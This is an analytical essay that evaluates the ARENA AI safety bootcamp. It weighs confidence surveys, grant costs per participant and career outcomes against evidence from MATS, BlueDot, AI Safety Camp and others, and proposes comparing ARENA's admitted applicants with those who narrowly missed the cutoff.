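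The question combines at least two things: whether a person wants to work in AI safety and whether they think they would be good at it. Five weeks among friendly people who work in the field could make someone want the work more without changing how good they think they would be at it. Confidence also doesn't predict much about jobs in these reports, since ARENA 7.0, the cohort that felt it had gained most, was the one without a confirmed role.

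Two participants in ARENA 4.0, however, became less sure that AI safety was right for them. Li and Hindmarch argued that this was also useful, because ARENA had let them test their fit at a "comparatively low-cost". They even expected a few such cases, as a sign that the material was hard enough to be a real test. Their argument is right in principle, because an engineer who discovers in a month that research doesn't suit them has avoided a much bigger mistake.

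If higher and lower confidence both count as success, the survey can't reveal a failure. It would be better to ask whether participants' confidence became more accurate. A good test of fit should make well-suited people more confident and badly suited people less confident. An average can't show whether this happened, and only the 4.0 report gives the number of participants who became less confident. Staff could check accuracy later by seeing whether those who became more confident were more likely to enter the field and stay in it.

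Participants can also change their minds about what kind of work to do. After ARENA 8.0, 18 of 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, four of them significantly, and one planned to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap. In 2023, an interest in governance was among the most common changes, which surprised O'Rourke and McDougall because they had set out to train people for technical work. They still saw value in having technically informed people in governance. A count of confirmed technical roles would exclude anyone who went into governance.

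### What a place costs

A reader commenting on the 4.0 report objected to the claim that ARENA is a low-cost test. The reader wrote that five weeks with all expenses paid did not look like an especially cheap way to learn that AI safety isn't for you, compared with, for example, a hackathon organised by the research group Apart. The reader also asked how much funding the run had received, because nobody could compare ARENA with other programmes without that figure.

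ARENA's reply was that it was "among the most cost-effective technical AI safety training programmes", but it gave no figure. It made several arguments instead:

- **Selection.** Admission is highly selective, so every participant has the potential to contribute. This is a weaker argument than it appears, because the most capable people are also the most likely to enter the field without help.
- **Low marginal cost.** Each extra participant is relatively cheap because there is no stipend. That matters when deciding whether to add a place. When deciding whether to fund the programme at all, a funder also has to count staff, office space and course development. Participants bear a cost too, as many give up five weeks' pay.
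- **Outcomes.** Four of 33 people had made "immediate transitions" to AI safety roles, and 24 more were "actively pursuing them". The report itself is more cautious. It doesn't say when the four got their offers, and the 24 include people who only planned to apply.
- **Low attrition.** Two people in 33 turning against AI safety work was, on this view, a low rate. But the report says only that they had become less certain, which is a long way from leaving.

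The last argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ARENA is a useful test of fit. If hardly anyone changes their mind, the course may be keeping people in the field, but it does little to separate those who suit the work from those who don't.

ARENA replied, correctly, that hackathons serve a different purpose and can't offer four weeks of training in current research methods. A weekend project is also too short to show someone whether they would enjoy months of research engineering. But it could put off people who would dislike the work before anyone pays for their flights, so hackathons make most sense as a cheaper first step.

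Another commenter supplied the missing figure, £245,895, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended for ARENA in 2024. Its support began in February 2023 with a grant of $18,800, and it later recommended $223,569 for the AI company Conjecture to host the programme and £100,000 for ARENA itself. O'Rourke and McDougall called the 2023 run "quite expensive" and expected to keep most of its value on a much tighter budget, partly by moving to LISA.

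The 2025 grant was more than three times the size of the previous one. Open Philanthropy first set it at £817,200, about a million dollars, and raised it to £845,790 in May 2025, according to *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. There seems to be no published grant for 2026, although in the 8.0 report Scriven thanked Coefficient Giving for its support.

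If the 2024 grant paid only for ARENA 4.0, it comes to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. The 2025 grant probably covered ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, because Scriven described ARENA 7.0 as part of "our 2025 grant period". That would be about £10,070 for each of the 84 participants in those three runs. ARENA spent more on better housing after complaints in 2024, which may explain part of the increase.

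Both figures are rough. Other donors may have contributed, which would make the true cost higher. Some of the money also probably benefited people who never came to London, and dividing a grant by the number of people at LISA leaves them out. After ARENA 5.0, staff decided that supporting people who study the material elsewhere would do more good than further small improvements to the bootcamp, and they have since built a new website for it. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026), a software engineer who worked through the course alone, rated it nine out of ten for usefulness and enjoyment, though studying alone could be isolating.

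Dividing the £245,895 by the four confirmed roles in ARENA 4.0 gives about £61,500 per role, but the cost of each career change ARENA caused could be higher or lower, because the reports don't show how many changes it caused. The cost would be higher if some of the four already had their offers, and lower if some of the 24 people who were applying or planning to apply later found work because of ARENA.

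The calculation a funder needs is

*cost per extra career = cost per participant ÷ increase in each participant's chance of an AI safety career.*

If ARENA raised the share of its participants who work in the field by 30 percentage points, its cost of £7,450 per participant would come to about £25,000 for each extra person in the field. The figure would be about £75,000 if the increase were ten points, and about £745,000 if it were one point. Spending £25,000 would be a bargain compared with a researcher's annual salary, while £745,000 would be very hard to justify. ARENA's reports don't provide enough evidence to tell which estimate is closest.

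## How the evidence compares with MATS and other programmes

To estimate how much ARENA raises someone's chance of an AI safety career, its staff would need to know what alumni went on to do and what they would have done without the programme. Several other programmes have better records of what their alumni went on to do, and two studies have made a serious attempt to estimate what participants would have done otherwise.

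MATS has published more figures than most programmes, but it trains people differently. ARENA teaches a set curriculum in four or five weeks, while MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on research with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. About three-quarters of fellows then continue in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's call for applications for summer 2026. For its autumn 2026 run, MATS offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, whereas ARENA pays no stipend. MATS also aims to produce research, and its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers by the start of 2026, while ARENA participants leave with engineering skills and a one-week capstone project.

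The two programmes' career rates therefore can't be compared. MATS keeps people for longer, gives them a mentor who can recommend them to employers, and measures their career outcomes later. Even if the programmes matched in these respects, the rates could mislead. Suppose 80% of one programme's alumni work in the field, but 70% would have done so anyway, while the figures for another are 40% and 10%. The first programme has twice the career rate, but it raised the share working in the field by 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second.

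### What MATS alumni went on to do

In October 2024, MATS posted an analysis of a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS reported that 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or AI control and 29% doing alignment research independently.

Those 72 were only 46% of the alumni, so MATS had no answer from about 85 people. If none of the 85 did alignment work, the share for all alumni would be

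*0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36%.*

If all of them did, it would be about 90%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%, but the survey can't show by how much.

An assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, shows how much survey results can depend on who replies. Holton and Yagudin, of the research firm Arb, got replies from 24 of 249 participants, and four of the 24 (17%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the share of all participants is only 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin therefore also looked up 101 participants, whether or not they had replied, and found that eight (7.9%) had plausibly changed course after the camp.

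MATS's more recent figures come with less detail, with neither a response rate nor a method. In 2025, MATS told applicants that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 gave about 80% for alumni in general. This later figure may include recent fellows who are still in the extension, who would count as working in the field while MATS funds them.

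MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published analysis also leaves the employment rate unclear, because its table shows 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organisation, while its text gives 50% to 80% or more. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger CV. If ARENA works in a similar way, the skills it teaches and its name on a CV may matter about equally to employers.

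The 2024 survey also asked alumni for their own view of the counterfactual, and 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. However, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argued that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That concern is fair, though motivation alone doesn't get anyone a mentor. It applies even more strongly to ARENA, because its participants are unpaid.

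### Using people's earlier plans

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, went further in evaluating its 2022 alignment course, a programme of readings and group discussions. Staff judged from applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and career plans that 18 of the 342 people they accepted were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff looked up all 342 online and sent out a survey. They found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, or 36% (BlueDot reports 37%).

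BlueDot's staff went back to the original applications of the 105 additional people in the field and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety, while 20 had shown no interest in such a career. BlueDot concluded that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the other 85 had got there sooner or become more effective. By this count, the course brought at most 6% of its students into the field, rather than 31%. The course cost £440 per student, so even if all 20 count, it cost about £7,500 for each person it brought in.

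Plans are an imperfect guide to what people would have done without the course. Some of the 85 might have given up, and some of the 20 might have become interested later, especially as ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation within the year. Still, the plans date from before the course, so enthusiasm or gratitude for it could not have influenced them.

Holton and Yagudin used research experience in much the same way. Of 101 people, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, excluding work from the camp itself. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and so had plausibly changed course. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and Yagudin is an alumnus of the camp,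 but excluding people with earlier research experience cut the camp's apparent successes by more than half.

If the same 5% to 10% applied to ARENA, which costs roughly £7,450 per participant, each extra person in the field would cost between £75,000 and £149,000. ARENA's rate may differ, however. Its training is more intensive, which should make its effect larger, but its participants are already more committed, so more of them might have entered the field anyway.

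ARENA's reports don't sort participants by their earlier career plans. O'Rourke and McDougall asked applicants about their career goals in 2023, so the bootcamp could have done this from its second run onwards. It would need to separate people who already had a safety job or offer, those who were applying for one, and those who were still deciding. A later job would be much stronger evidence of the bootcamp's effect for someone in the last group.

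### When several programmes count the same career

People often attend more than one programme before they find a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses 647 profiles that Clay collected of participants and alumni from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS. ARENA was not among the nine because Clay focused on late-stage programmes that could lead straight to a job. About one in five people had done at least one other fellowship, 80 of them before the one Clay was studying and 72 after it.

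Around 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. Clay called this result rough because it relied partly on AI tools and partly on judging each profile by eye. The database also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who stay in the field have more reason to mention it. When asked, Clay estimated that about 30 people worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, which is relevant to the old worry that safety training also produces capabilities researchers.

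Seven people had gone directly between MATS and ARENA, in either order. The real overlap is probably larger, because people tend to leave less senior programmes off their profiles. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had gained machine learning skills at ARENA after MATS, and would have preferred to attend MATS a year later. Others trained first and then moved into research, including the ARENA 2.0 participants who went on to the ERA fellowship in Cambridge.

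When someone attends both programmes, it is hard to decide which should get credit for their career. Suppose they needed ARENA to get into MATS and needed MATS to get a job. Each programme can truthfully claim to have caused the career, so a funder who adds up the claims will count two careers instead of one. If either programme alone would have been enough, neither can claim the career, because the person would have had it without that programme, even though the two together produced it. For people who attend both, it makes more sense to compare the programmes' combined cost with their combined effect than to divide the credit.

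ARENA also contributes to other programmes through its teaching materials. In 2023, a group of MATS participants under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used them during their training phase, and six of the 15 ranked them among their three most helpful resources. ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, also asked to use parts of them. ARENA had itself based much of its interpretability chapter on material that Nanda had published.

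None of these users appears in ARENA's participant surveys. By the time of the 2.0 report, more than 2,800 people had visited the site with the exercises and over 300 had joined a Slack group, compared with the 16 who filled in the exit survey. A visit may mean little, but if even a few dozen people worked through the course, they would outnumber a cohort. ARENA could learn something about them by asking MATS and similar programmes to include questions about its materials in their surveys.

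### Following people who just missed a place

The studies differ most in when they measured careers and whom they reached.

| | When | Who it covers | Outcome | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 to 8.0 | Last day | Nearly everyone who finished | Offers, applications and plans | Participants' accounts of a few cases |
| MATS, 2024 | About six months to two years later | 46% of alumni | Current work and publications | Alumni's own estimates |
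| BlueDot, 2022 course | About two years later | All 342 people, looked up online | Roughly full-time AI safety work | Plans stated in applications |
| Holton and Yagudin | Three to five camps later | 101 participants, looked up individually | First publication on AI or AI safety | Earlier research experience |
| Clay | Varies | People who list a fellowship on LinkedIn | AI safety work, judged by eye | None |

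ARENA has by far the highest survey response rate, but it surveys participants at the least useful time. Looking alumni up online, as BlueDot did, would fix the timing but miss some who have no public profile.

None of the five has a comparison group. Nor do any of the 17 programmes in the audit by Thomas-Walters, which included both ARENA and MATS: not one had published a follow-up of rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above an admissions cutoff with people just below it. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, then

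*effect of a place ≈ share of near-admits in the field − share of near-misses in the field.*

The suggested outcome is full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, which researchers can mostly check online. Others have used the design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

It depends on admissions scores being a poor guide to small differences between applicants, which seems to be true at MATS. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of several years of applications, found that application materials explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. Mentors rated only applicants who were admitted, which tends to weaken any correlation, and coding speed may matter more at a bootcamp than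 at MATS. Even so, the result gives ARENA a good reason to check its own coding test.

A member of ML4Good's team objected that most of a programme's value comes from its best few participants, whom a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would leave out. Replying to another commenter who had made a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect may be largest near the cutoff. Neither view can be ruled out without data on both the best applicants and those near the cutoff. The near-miss figure is the right one for deciding whether ARENA should take 35 people instead of 30, but it is weaker evidence on whether ARENA should exist.

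Three complications would affect the result at ARENA:

- **Second chances.** Rejected applicants often try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Researchers should keep such people in the near-miss group even if they later get in, which makes the estimate cautious but fair.
- **Free materials.** Near-misses can study ARENA's course online, so the comparison, like the self-study estimates, would leave out the value of the curriculum.
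- **Competition for jobs.** If an ARENA participant beats a near-miss to the same post, one group gains a job and the other loses one. The gap between them grows, but the field has no more people than before.

The biggest obstacle is sample size. With 15 people on each side of the cutoff and about half of them in the field, the margin of error would be around 36 percentage points. Combining five runs, with 75 people on each side, would reduce it to 16 points. That could detect an effect of 30 points but not one of 10, which would take at least 190 people on each side. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended that programmes pool their data.

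Choosing at random among borderline applicants would give cleaner evidence. When a commenter suggested this for MATS, its co-founder Ryan Kidd objected that mentors choose their own fellows and volunteer their time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. ARENA would face the same delay, but its own staff decide who gets in, so the objection about mentors would not apply.

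After the audit, ML4Good published its impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated analysis. ARENA may be closer than either to providing a comparison, since its staff have already analysed borderline applicants and would only need to publish the results.
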